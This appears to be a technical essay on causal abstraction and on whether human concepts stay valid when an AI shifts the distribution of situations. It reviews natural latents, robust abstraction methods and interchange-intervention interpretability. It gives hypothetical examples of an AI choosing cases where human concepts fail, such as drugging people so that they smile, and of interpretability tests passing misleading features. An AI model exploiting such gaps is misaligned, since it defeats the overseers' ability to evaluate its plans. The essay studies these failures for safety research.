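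The converse also holds. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because conditioning on X1 makes it constant and therefore independent of X2. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X1 alone determines it. The same argument with X2 shows that X2 alone must also determine it, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken the theorem's guarantee only slightly. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

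### What happens to a natural latent when an AI acts

An AI can undermine this guarantee by changing the distribution over observations, as the earlier example of happiness shows. Let X1 be whether someone smiles and X2 whether they cooperate. In the past both always matched wellbeing, so wellbeing was a natural latent. Either one revealed it, and nothing else linked the two.

Suppose wellbeing is high half the time, and an AI starts flipping a fair coin for each person to decide whether to give them a drug that reverses their expressions. Smiling is now statistically independent of wellbeing, and therefore of cooperation. The only exact natural latent over smiles and cooperation is a constant, which carries no information. Yet wellbeing still causes cooperation and presumably matters to people as much as before.

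The theorem in *Natural Latents* couldn't have shown in advance which variable to follow. It proves that any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. Under the old distribution, smiling was also a natural latent, because it always equalled wellbeing. The two determine each other only until the drug arrives. If the AI knew about its plan while the person didn't, their predictions about the future already differed, so the theorem didn't apply to future observations.

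Requiring a latent to be natural under every distribution over the observations would rule out almost every latent. If a distribution gives every combination of X1 and X2 positive probability, redundancy requires f1(x1) = f2(x2) for every pair of values, which is possible only if both functions are constant. Informative natural latents exist because some combinations never or almost never occur.

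The agents' concepts can also differ greatly when their predictions are similar. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the channel works and the output copies the input, while the other is almost sure that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. By a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. But the message is very nearly a natural latent for the first agent, while a latent with no content is very nearly natural for the second, so the two latents differ by a million bits.

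An AI that repaired the channel would create the case the second agent had all but ruled out. The post recovers part of the guarantee by building latents from fresh random copies of each part of the observations given the other parts. The two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what each value implies about the observations. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of parts grows. A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), gives a more positive result: a latent that stays natural as the weights in a mixture of distributions change is natural for each distribution in the mixture. This helps with changes between known distributions, but someone still has to specify which distributions belong in the mixture.

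One reader of the tiny-mixtures post objected that concepts should change after small but decisive evidence, such as an experiment that settles which of two theories of the brain is right. This seems correct for concepts used for prediction, but it is less convincing for concepts that express values, since people who care about wellbeing don't stop caring about it when faces no longer reveal it.

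### The price of a finer model

A person who insists on uniformity has to change their model wherever it fails, by making it either finer or coarser.

The context map can send two low-level contexts to the same high-level context only if they lead to the same high-level outcome under every allowed intervention. The human model therefore needs at least one context for each distinct list of outcomes. In the room with two bulbs, the eight low-level contexts give only four lists, because it doesn't matter which bulb works. In the treatment example, the AI's four contexts give four different lists, so none of them can be merged. Once the person adds patient type, as the repair requires, their model is the same as the AI's except for the names.

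A uniform human model doesn't always have to be as detailed as the AI's. If 20 yes-or-no genes determined a patient's type, the AI's model would distinguish about a million combinations, but a uniform human model would still need only "helped" and "harmed". The person has to add only the details that change how patients respond.

But the number of possible responses can grow quickly. With one treatment, a patient might respond in four ways. They might recover in either case, in neither case, only with treatment or only without it. Three drugs, each given or withheld, allow eight combinations and so 2^8 = 256 kinds of patient. Five drugs allow 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion kinds. The AI's model may contain far fewer kinds, but a person who wants to be ready for any population can't leave out any that it does contain.

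In the insurance example, the missing detail is part of the action itself, so adding background variables to the human model isn't enough. The person has to split "cheap" into Plan 1 and Plan 2, which turns the coarse variable into the detailed one. Uniformity even forbids grouping Plans 1 and 3 as "good plans". Each approves 90% of claims, so a customer who knew nothing more would happily take either, but they may refuse different claims, and a context map has to match each claim separately.

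The difference between the two plans matters only to an agent that can predict individual claims. If the plans' decisions are independent, an AI with that ability could choose between them for each customer and make the approval rate anything from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

A finer model makes approval harder, because people have to predict results with it. A person who could follow the AI's full model would hardly need an abstraction. A finer model can also make it harder to find out what a word refers to, as in the happiness example. Evaluation with a known τ avoids both problems.

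### The price of a coarser model

The other way to achieve uniformity is to remove whatever the model gets wrong. The treatment model would be uniform if it dropped recovery and kept only whether a patient receives treatment. But then no utility function over its states could depend on whether the patient recovers. Likewise, dropping approval would preserve the category of cheap plans, but the insurance model would no longer include whether claims succeed.

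The extreme case is a model with one state and one context, whose only intervention is to do nothing. The map τ sends everything to that state, and ω sends every action to "do nothing". The two routes then agree for every distribution and every action. Since τ and the context map are both surjective, requiring surjectivity doesn't exclude this model. Every utility function over its single state is constant, so a cured population and a dead one get the same utility.

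Anyone who demands uniformity must therefore also list the distinctions that the human model has to keep, such as whether patients recover. Otherwise the easiest way to satisfy the demand is to discard the things people care about. But once the list is fixed, a model that fails to be uniform can be repaired only by making it finer.

### Do rare cases matter?

Beckers and colleagues' argument for leaving out rare boundary cases applies here too. Someone who says that a gas will stay spread out is right to ignore the tiny fraction of molecular arrangements that would bring it back together. If every such exception counted against a concept, people would have to give up temperature as well as total cholesterol.

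The argument fails if an agent's search favours the rare cases. Suppose one method in 1,000 is a boundary case in which a human concept misleads. A person who picks a method at random hits a boundary case with probability 0.001. Now suppose an AI draws 1,000 methods at random and takes the cheapest, and that boundary cases are always cheaper than ordinary ones. It will choose a boundary case whenever its sample contains one, which happens with probability

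1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

With 5,000 methods the probability is above 0.99. If cost were unrelated to boundary cases, the probability would stay at 0.001 however many methods the AI compared. So the danger comes from a link between what the AI searches for and what the human concept leaves out. Such links are easy to imagine. For example, a plan that refuses most claims is probably cheaper to provide.

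The number of options the AI can try also matters. An AI sampling at random would need around 10^30 attempts to find an arrangement of just 100 molecules that puts them all in one half of a box, and it could not succeed for a litre of gas. It can find the worse of two cheap insurance plans by looking at both. People can therefore keep treating temperature as an average in a sealed box of gas, but they should split the concept "cheap plan" in two before they let an AI buy a plan.

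## Can an abstraction be made to hold over a limited range of distributions?

Many human concepts are probably less robust than the temperature of a sealed gas but more robust than "cheap plan". For these concepts, people need to know how far the distribution over contexts can shift before the abstraction becomes unreliable, and whether they can find an abstraction that stays reliable over a wider range.

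### Two ways to measure the error

Beckers and colleagues measure how much the two routes disagree in one context at a time. As before, let d(u, i) be the distance between the high-level states that the two routes produce in context u under intervention i. The worst-case abstraction error is

the maximum of d(u, i) over all contexts u and allowed interventions i.

The expected abstraction error weights the contexts by their probabilities. It is

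the maximum, over allowed interventions i, of the sum over contexts u of Pr_L(u) × d(u, i).

Both definitions use the context map that gives the smallest result. For the expected error, the map must also turn Pr_L into the person's distribution Pr_H.

Suppose a wrong prediction counts as a distance of 1, and the human model is wrong only in contexts with a total probability of 0.001. The worst-case error is then 1, and the expected error is 0.001. A worst-case error of zero means the models agree in every context, so the abstraction is uniform. Beckers and colleagues also suggest a third measure, the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, for people who worry about serious mistakes but can tolerate small ones.

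They let the user choose the distance. A researcher who doesn't care about people's height, for example, can ignore errors about height. The difference in utility between the two predicted states is a natural choice for approving plans. The expected error then limits how far the human model can misjudge any option, so a person who chooses by that model loses at most twice the error. But anyone who changes their values has to calculate the error again.

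The expected error is stricter than comparing probabilities, because it can be above zero even when the two routes give the same probabilities. The coin-flip model of treatment shows this, contrary to Beckers and colleagues' statement that the error is zero exactly when the probabilities match. When the two types of patient are equally common, the model's probabilities match, but whichever coin result the context map gives a patient, the model is wrong about that patient either with treatment or without it. The errors for "treat" and "withhold treatment" therefore add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5.

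### How fast can the error grow?

Suppose an AI changes the distribution over contexts from Pr_L to Pr_L′, but makes no context more than k times as likely as before. Keep the same context map, and let the person update their probabilities through it. For every intervention i,

sum of Pr_L′(u) × d(u, i) ≤ sum of k × Pr_L(u) × d(u, i) = k × (sum of Pr_L(u) × d(u, i)).

The expected error therefore grows at most k-fold. In the example, if the AI makes the troublesome contexts account for half of all cases, they become 500 times as likely and the expected error rises from 0.001 to 0.5, which is the most the bound allows.

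Sometimes the way an AI selects cases limits k. If it looks at n cases drawn at random and picks one, the chance that a given context is among them is at most n times its original probability, so k is at most n. A clinic with ten random applicants for each place could raise the expected error from 0.001 to at most 0.01, even if it always picked the applicant about whom the human model was most wrong. With a thousand applicants per place, the bound is 1 and is no longer useful.

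There is no bound for a context that used to have probability zero, because any multiple of zero is zero and so no finite k allows the context to occur. When an AI produces such a context, as with the drug that makes miserable people smile, the expected error can go from zero to its maximum.

The k-fold bound also fails if we measure the error by comparing overall probabilities. Raising the share of type A patients from 50% to 90% makes no context more than 1.8 times as likely. Yet the gap between the fair-coin prediction and the real recovery rate under treatment grows from 0 to 0.4, when the bound would keep it at 1.8 times 0, which is 0. Even if the trial statistics match perfectly, we can't predict from them how fast the match will deteriorate. To use the bound, people need to know how often the human model is wrong about individual cases.

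### A model that holds for part of the range

An abstraction can also hold exactly for many distributions but not all. In the treatment example, suppose a person believes the treatment never harms anyone, although it harms type B patients. Their model has three kinds of patient: those the treatment helps, those who recover with or without it, and those who don't recover in either case.

Let a be the share of type A patients, and suppose that type has nothing to do with the treatment a patient would ordinarily receive. A fraction a recover if doctors treat everyone, and 1 − a recover if doctors treat no one. The person can match both figures by setting the shares in their own model to

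- helped: 2a − 1
- recover anyway: 1 − a
- don't recover either way: 1 − a.

These add up to 1, and none is negative if a is at least one half. With 90% type A, the person would say the treatment helps 80% of patients and makes no difference to the rest. They would correctly predict recovery rates of 90% and 10%, and would approve the treatment, whereas someone using the coin-flip model would reject it.

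This model is wrong about every type B patient, so it isn't uniform. But it gives the right expected utilities for every population with at least as many type A as type B patients, provided that the AI tells the person the new shares. It fails when type B patients outnumber type A, because the person's model would then need a negative share of patients whom the treatment helps. So an abstraction can hold over a limited range of distributions, but finding one and choosing the right range are harder problems.

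### Learning a robust abstraction

Felekis and colleagues developed a way to learn abstractions for a limited set of distributions. They define a (ρ, ι)-abstraction, where ρ is a pair of distributions, one over each model's contexts, and ι is a pair of corresponding interventions. Intervening on the detailed model and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting first and then making the corresponding intervention on the abstract model. This must hold for every pair of distributions in a chosen set and for every allowed intervention. Since exact agreement is rare, their algorithm, DiRoCA, searches for the map with the smallest worst-case error over the set.

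The set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the one estimated from data. One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability from place to place, and the distance between them is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows every case to move by 0.1, or 1% of cases to move by 1 while the rest stay put.

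Unlike the k-fold bound, a Wasserstein ball can include contexts that never occurred before, as long as they are rare or close to familiar ones. But it limits how much the frequencies of common cases can change. If changing a patient's type counts as a move of 1, then going from 50% to 90% type A moves 40% of the patients, and the distance is √0.4, or about 0.63.

DiRoCA applies to models in which each variable equals some function of its causes plus a noise term. The noise terms are the exogenous variables. The algorithm starts by subtracting the predicted value of each variable from its observed value, which leaves the noise. It then alternates between two steps. In one, an adversary shifts the noise values, within the radius, to make the two routes disagree as much as possible. In the other, the algorithm adjusts the abstraction map to reduce the disagreement. The map is a matrix T, so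 every high-level variable is a weighted sum of low-level ones. The whole problem is to

minimise over T the maximum, over distributions in the ball, of the average error across interventions.

This is an average across interventions, so it can be small even when the error for one intervention is large. The same is true of the average that Dyer and colleagues use.

The first of two theorems gives the radius the ball needs to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. For a model with d noise terms, where d is more than 2, and a large number N of samples, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With six noise terms, halving the radius takes 64 times as much data. The formula also contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so even the theoretical radius is partly a guess. Felekis and colleagues chose these constants by hand, setting one of them to 1 for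 the linear problems and to between 10 and 1,000 for the harder ones.

The second theorem limits the damage the adversary can do. Let Z be the mismatch between the two routes on the original data, and let r_L and r_H be the total amounts by which the adversary can shift the low-level and high-level noise. The worst-case squared error is at most the average, over interventions, of

(r_H + ‖Z‖ + r_L × ‖T‖)²,

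where ‖Z‖ is the size of the mismatch and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a change in the low-level variables. The three terms add because, at worst, both shifts push in the same direction as the original mismatch. For a single sample with a mismatch of 0.3, shifts of up to 0.1 at each level and a stretch of 2, the limit is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)² = 0.36. Without the adversary, the squared error is 0.09.

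### How well did it work?

Felekis and colleagues tested DiRoCA on several problems. In the detailed model of the simplest problem, smoking leads to tar in the lungs and tar leads to cancer. The coarse model leaves out the tar. A larger lung cancer simulation, with linear and nonlinear versions, has six variables in the detailed model and three in the coarse one. A real dataset from battery manufacturing relates a machine setting to the amount of material deposited on an electrode, which one laboratory measured at two places and another recorded as a single number. The last problem maps coloured images of digits, each made of 3,072 numbers, to codes of 64 numbers.

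The researchers trained each map on clean data and then added random noise to the test data. The table compares DiRoCA with an ordinary method that differs only in having a radius of zero. "Theory" means the radius from the first theorem, and "tuned" means the radius that did best in that setting. "Gaussian" means the method works with means and variances instead of individual samples. The error measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

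| Problem | Ordinary, clean | DiRoCA tuned, clean | Ordinary, full noise | DiRoCA theory, full noise | DiRoCA tuned, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (Gaussian) | 1.25 | 1.74 | 6.74 | 11.28 | 2.37 |
| Smoking (samples) | 57.0 | 58.9 | 393.0 | 674.4 | 357.9 |
| Lung cancer, linear (Gaussian) | 5.45 | 6.81 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 23.0 |
| Lung cancer, linear (samples) | 309.8 | 311.2 | 1,290.7 | 2,928.4 | 981.6 |
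| Lung cancer, nonlinear | 16.4 | 9.0 | 877.5 | 808.2 | 121.6 |
| Batteries | 93.5 | 77.8 | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
| Coloured digits | 87.6 | 20.1 | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |

On clean data, the tuned version's error was 0.4% to 39% higher than the ordinary method's in all four linear settings. Under full noise, the tuned version had the lower error in every case, and on the coloured digits its error was about 460 times smaller. The battery result is weak evidence because the dataset was small and the spreads of the two errors, 268.4 ± 141.8 and 320.2 ± 148.2, overlap heavily.

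The radius from the theory did much worse. In three of the four linear settings, it did worse under full noise than having no robustness at all. On the digits it easily beat the ordinary method, but its score of 215.0 is still poor. The paper's appendix gives almost the same figures for this problem as percentage relative errors, and a map that always returned zeros would score 100 on that scale.

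The tuned radius helps only people who have data from the changed conditions, because they need that data to find the best radius. Nobody has it before an AI creates those conditions.

The noise test also favours a particular kind of map. In the problems scored by squared error on both models' data, the noise in the low-level data is independent of the noise in the high-level data, so no map can predict one from the other. If the noise has variance σ² and there are h high-level variables, it adds on average

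σ² × (h + the sum of the squared weights in T)

to the error. A map can therefore do well by having small weights. That is useful against faulty sensors, but it doesn't show that the map has found the pattern a human word refers to.

In another test, which is closer to a deliberate change, Felekis and colleagues rotated the digit images by 90 degrees. The relative error was 30.7% for tuned DiRoCA and 3,585.9% for the ordinary method. The difference is impressive because neither map's training data included rotated images. However, the researchers first corrected each map's average output using the true codes of the rotated images, and people wouldn't have the true codes after an unprecedented change.

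### Does an unlimited radius give uniformity?

Felekis and colleagues present their definition as a bridge between the two older ones. With a radius of zero it approximates an exact transformation, and as the radius grows without limit it is supposed to approximate a uniform one. The second claim is mistaken, because the definitions treat the high-level distribution differently:

- A uniform transformation requires that for every Pr_L there is some Pr_H that matches it.
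- A (ρ, ι)-abstraction requires that every Pr_L in the set matches every Pr_H in the set.

The room with two bulbs satisfies the first condition but fails the second, because a large enough set includes a case where the bulbs keep the lamps on with probability 0.99 but the person estimates that probability as 3/4.

A smaller example shows what this does to the algorithm. Let the low-level model have one variable, X = U, and the high-level model one variable, Y = V. The map that sends X to the same value of Y is a uniform abstraction, with a context map that sets V to U. Now let DiRoCA choose a map that multiplies X by some t of at least zero, from a single sample in which U and V are both 1. The adversary can move U and V by up to r each, so the worst gap between the two routes is

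|t − 1| + t × r + r.

At t = 1 the gap is 2r, and at t = 0 it is 1 + r. The best choice is therefore t = 1 when r is below 1 and t = 0 when r is above 1, even though t = 0 sends every state of the AI's model to the same human description. At r = 2, the perfect abstraction (t = 1) has a worst gap of 4, while the useless one (t = 0) has a worst gap of 3. The same thing happens with larger models. As the adversary is allowed more low-level noise, any map that stretches that noise produces too large a gap, so the best T shrinks towards zero.

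The paper's appendix discusses the paper's relation to uniform transformations, but describes them as requiring agreement "across all possible pairs of environments". In a footnote, Beckers and colleagues instead require some matching Pr_H for every Pr_L. The appendix mentions their context map, but calls its existence a strong assumption and treats the two distributions as independent instead. The context map picks out the matching Pr_H, so leaving it out changes the definition.

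Requiring agreement for every pair makes sense if the person doesn't know what has changed. Someone who still thinks the lamps are on with probability 3/4 will make worse decisions when the true figure is 0.99, and the all-pairs error includes the effect of that outdated belief. But if the AI reports the new probabilities, the error should include only the mismatch that remains after the person has updated. The algorithm would then minimise over T, maximise over Pr_L in the set, and for each Pr_L use the Pr_H that fits best.

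In the small example, t = 1 then has no error at any radius. But t = 0 has no error either, because the person can always match it by setting V to 0. The corrected version would therefore also have to require that the map keep the distinctions people care about, as a uniform abstraction does.

### Would the range cover what an AI does?

Even with the definition corrected, a ball whose radius comes from sample size protects against the difference between the data and the population that produced them, when it needs to cover the changes the AI can cause. The radius shrinks towards zero as people collect more data about the past, even if the AI can change the future just as much as before. A hospital with a million patient records would get a smaller ball than one with a thousand, even if both had the same AI running enrolment.

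A Wasserstein ball also extends equally in every direction, whereas an AI's changes have a purpose. Suppose 60% of patients are type A, and an AI can raise the share to 90% by advertising in certain places but can't lower it. The model in which treatment never harms anyone holds for every population the AI can produce. A ball large enough to include the 90% population also includes one with 30% type A, since both are 30 percentage points away. The model fails for the 30% population, so a method based on the ball would reject the model even though the AI can't produce that population.

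Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, separate these two uses of a ball. One protects against sampling error, and the other covers a population that nobody has observed. In their example, researchers test a therapy in city hospitals and doctors then use it in a rural region. Their method, TraCA, starts from a trusted model of the first population. The user states which equations may differ in the second population and by how much, and TraCA calculates an interval for the therapy's effect there.

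The user can also state the direction of the expected change. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where U averages zero, and someone sets X to 1, so that Y averages 2. If the coefficient 2 may change by up to 0.5 either way, and the average of U by up to 0.1, then the average of Y must lie between 1.4 and 2.6. If the user instead expects the coefficient to rise by between 0.5 and 1.5, the range is 2.4 to 3.6. A symmetric set that allowed a rise of 1.5 would also allow a fall of 1.5, which would widen the range to 0.4 to 3.6.

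This example shows why TraCA treats changes in equations separately from changes in exogenous variables. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 3 increases Y by 1 when X is set to 1, and has no effect when X is set to 0. A shift in U would change Y by the same amount in both cases. So no ball of distributions over U, however large its radius, can represent the new coefficient. Uniformity doesn't cover such a change either, unless the AI's model has a variable for the coefficient.

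Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues tested TraCA on three families of simulated problems and one ecological dataset. The intervals contained the true values when the radius was large enough for the real shift. For average outcomes, intervals that used the direction in which the question depends on the model were several times narrower than the general ones. Some of the general intervals were too wide to be informative. But TraCA compares two populations described by the same variables, so it doesn't yet connect an AI's model to a coarser human one. The user also has to know which equations might change and by how much.

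Other robust methods share this last limitation. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) classifies methods by the shifts they assume may occur, and notes that distributionally robust optimisation, the approach behind DiRoCA, needs a set of distributions fixed in advance. We might be able to choose a reasonable set for a rural hospital from public health records, but the set for a capable AI depends on what the AI can do and what it is trying to achieve.

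The approach in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) fits this case better. It represents a shift as an intervention on the planner's causal model, so the planner can evaluate a policy under a particular shift. If the shift is unknown, the planner tracks the probabilities of the conditions it might be in. When an AI causes the shift itself, its model can predict the distribution that each plan would produce, and people can check the abstraction on those distributions instead of over a ball of distributions.

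In the clinic, suppose the AI could enrol patients as usual, advertise until 90% are type A, or test applicants and admit only type A. The model in which treatment never harms anyone gives the right recovery rates under all three plans, because at least half the patients are type A in each. Checking these three plans would no longer be enough if the AI found a fourth, such as recruiting from a cheaper district where most patients are type B.

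## How could anyone tell whether an abstraction will hold in new states?

To check an abstraction on the distributions that an AI's plans would produce, people need evidence about populations that don't exist yet. Past records can't supply all of it, however many there are. In the clinic where half the patients are type A, the coin-flip model correctly predicts the result of every trial but is wrong about how each patient responds.

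### What trials in one population leave open

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses the same system, under other names, as a textbook example of a causal structure that experiments barely reveal.

We can work out how much a trial leaves open. Let r1 be the recovery rate with treatment and r0 the rate without it. The share h of patients who recover only if treated must satisfy

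max(0, r1 − r0) ≤ h ≤ min(r1, 1 − r0).

When both rates are one half, h can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The coin-flip model is at one end and the AI's model is at the other. The range narrows to a single value only if one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1, which no finite trial can establish.

This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version based on measure theory, in which experimental results settle all counterfactual questions only for a negligible set of causal models. Ibeling and Icard prove a topological version and also conclude that we cannot statistically verify any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments. The reason, according to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that nobody can rerun an experiment on treated patients to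 see how they would have done without the drug.

A uniform human model has to match these counterfactual probabilities as well as experimental results. So trials in a single population can show that a human model isn't uniform, if no high-level distribution fits the results, but they can't show that it is.

### Trials in other populations

A trial in a town with a different mix of patients can show that the coin-flip model is wrong there. If 60% of the town is type A, 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. With 100 patients in each group, that 20-point gap is almost three times its standard error, so the trial would probably detect it. If the town is 51% type A, the gap is only two percentage points, and the trial would need about 10,000 patients in each group to provide equally strong evidence.

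The 60% trial is consistent with the model in which treatment never harms anyone, because that model fits any town with at least as many type A as type B patients. Only a town where treated patients do worse than untreated ones could refute the model.

The convexity result for uniform abstractions implies that a human model that fits two populations also fits every blend of them. Two trials at the extremes of what an AI could bring about are therefore more informative than twenty in typical towns. The most informative trial would use patients of a single type, but recruiting them requires someone who can recognise the type.

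Even many trials don't fully reveal how patients respond to a treatment. Patients can respond in four ways, so each population has three independent unknown shares, but each trial supplies only two recovery rates. Comparing towns is also difficult, because if the treatment works better in one town, the mix of patients may differ, or a local condition that neither model includes may change how the treatment acts. Such a condition would change the equations, and mixing known populations doesn't account for that.

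### Running the same case twice

Neural networks are easier to study than patients because researchers can run the same input repeatedly with different interventions inside the network. The input is the network's exogenous variable, so each input is one context. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that for language models the distributions at all three levels of the causal hierarchy take the same form, at least for questions that condition only on the model's root variable.

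Researchers do have to intervene, though. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports an audit of 50 image-reading networks. The causal model that their designers intended failed to predict 52% of the results of small interventions, and the networks' accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal this. In a related test, networks trained on up to 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But these networks had learned to read colours, so when the researchers changed one variable at a time, their outputs differed half the time from those of a network that reads shapes. The smiling and wellbeing example has the same problem. Interventions could narrow 64 candidate explanations down to ones that predict the network's behaviour, provided the right one was among them.

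The usual test is an interchange intervention. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, apply it to GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the network first adds X and Y, stores the result P, and then adds Z. To test it:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as 5 + 1 + 7, and record the activity in the part thought to hold P. Here P should be 6.
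2. Run it on a base input, such as 2 + 3 + 4, but overwrite that part with the recorded activity.
3. Compare the answer with the hypothesis, which predicts 6 + 4 = 10.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's answer matches the prediction. Each swap tests a single case, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out as they do in the clinic.

In the middle layers, no hypothesis with any internal structure was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues therefore used different hypotheses for different inputs, and assigned the remaining inputs to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. They also tried this on a logic task with only 64 possible inputs. At perfect accuracy, the single hypotheses in one set each covered at most 50% of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although neither of its parts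 reached 50% alone.

Both tasks are small enough to test swaps between every pair of inputs. A perfect score on a group of inputs therefore holds for any distribution over that group, which is close to a uniform guarantee for the swaps within it. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers sample them.

### What does a high score show?

Accuracy measured on a sample estimates the average accuracy over the distribution that produced the sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines every such score relative to a stated distribution over inputs and another over interventions. The distribution over interventions matters as much as the one over inputs. Asiaee took a network that reads handwritten digits and simplified one layer from 512 units to 256 by dropping the units that varied least. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of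 being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. None of the twelve simplified networks in the experiment reached 90% agreement at the 50% rate.

Tests can establish a high average success rate and still miss rare failures. If 10,000 random swaps all succeed, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, since a rate that high would go unnoticed about one time in twenty. Each swap uses two inputs, so if an AI makes no input more than ten times as likely, a pair can still become up to a hundred times as likely. Under the bound on expected error, the failure rate could then rise to 3%. The bound doesn't cover inputs that never occurred before.

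A score can also be high because the map between the network and the hypothesis is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be aligned with every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that the network's internal state still identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can then work out from the state which answer the algorithm would give, and choose a new state that makes the network produce it, so the map performs the computation that people wanted to find in the network.

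This also happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads that two people found a mango and that one of them gave it to the other, and it must name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task. However, accuracy was low when the names in the test differed from those used to fit the map. Testing on new content can therefore reveal that a map has only memorised its training cases.

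Allowing only linear maps would not fully solve the problem, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find features the network doesn't use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) still offers some support for the restriction, since its authors knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

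Suppose a network's state includes a number g that records whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and a number n that makes the next verb plural when it is above zero. The network doesn't use g to choose the verb. The base sentence is about one man, with state (−1, −0.5), and the source sentence is about one woman, with state (1, −0.5). If we replace only the part of the base state that lies along the diagonal between g and n with the same part of the source state, the base state moves to (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. The swap creates an apparent connection between women and plural verbs by raising n above zero.

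Sutter and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-1b, a real language model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, when it added two-digit numbers. A feature that seemed to represent carrying the one passed the interchange test, but deleting it only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

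Such a feature could seriously mislead anyone attempting value transfer. A supposed "happiness" variable could respond to smiles, influence the AI's reports about happiness and pass every swap test, even though the AI's plans depended on something else.

### Inputs unlike the test data

Some evidence suggests that a good abstraction of a network remains useful when the network's inputs change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. They used five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and changed each task in two ways, for example by adding typos or using another language.

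Huang and colleagues' best method starts with a causal variable found on ordinary inputs. It copies the variable's value from a new input into several inputs that the network is known to handle correctly, and checks whether the answers change as the high-level model predicts. If they do, the network is probably still using the same mechanism. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When they changed the currency in a task about prices, this method scored 0.856, while the network's confidence scored 0.631. When they changed the language in a task about names, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767. The method was best in eight of the ten changed settings.

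This is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues chose changes that left the structure of each task alone. For example, checking whether a price lies between two limits is the same task in dollars or lira. An AI that drugs people into smiling changes which variables are correlated, and the experiments don't cover that kind of change. A near-perfect interchange score also isn't enough to show that an abstraction will hold in new states, because some variables with strong causal effects on ordinary inputs were poor predictors on the changed ones.

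### Can the AI's own model be trusted?

Everything so far compares the human model with the AI's model. If the AI's model is wrong about new states, agreement between the two doesn't show that the human model is right about them, and evaluation gives wrong answers even with a perfect τ.

One reason for optimism is that capable agents need accurate models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n subgoals. Its failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of that best. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

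√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent either-or goals and infers from its choices which option it can achieve more reliably. If the agent never falls short on goals with up to 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability of a transition is at most 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.001, the maximum error is about 0.006, six times the probability. Such an agent might treat the rare transition as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. To reduce the maximum error to 0.001, the agent would have to never fall short on goals with up to about 2,000 steps.

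The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. Irreversible acts violate the second assumption, and they are the acts for which we most need the AI's model to be right.

More importantly, an agent can be good at every goal in one environment without knowing why its actions work. Suppose a new patient from the half-and-half population arrives at each step, and the agent sees only treatment and recovery. The coin-flip model has the same transition probabilities as the true one, so an agent using it could pursue every goal as well as possible. But it would fail when the mix of patients changed.

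Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied that harder requirement in 2024 and proved that an agent which keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model of what generates its data. In the clinic, an agent that chooses well whether 50%, 90% or 10% of patients are type A has to know that the right treatment depends on the mix. An agent therefore needs less causal knowledge to do well across tasks than across environments.

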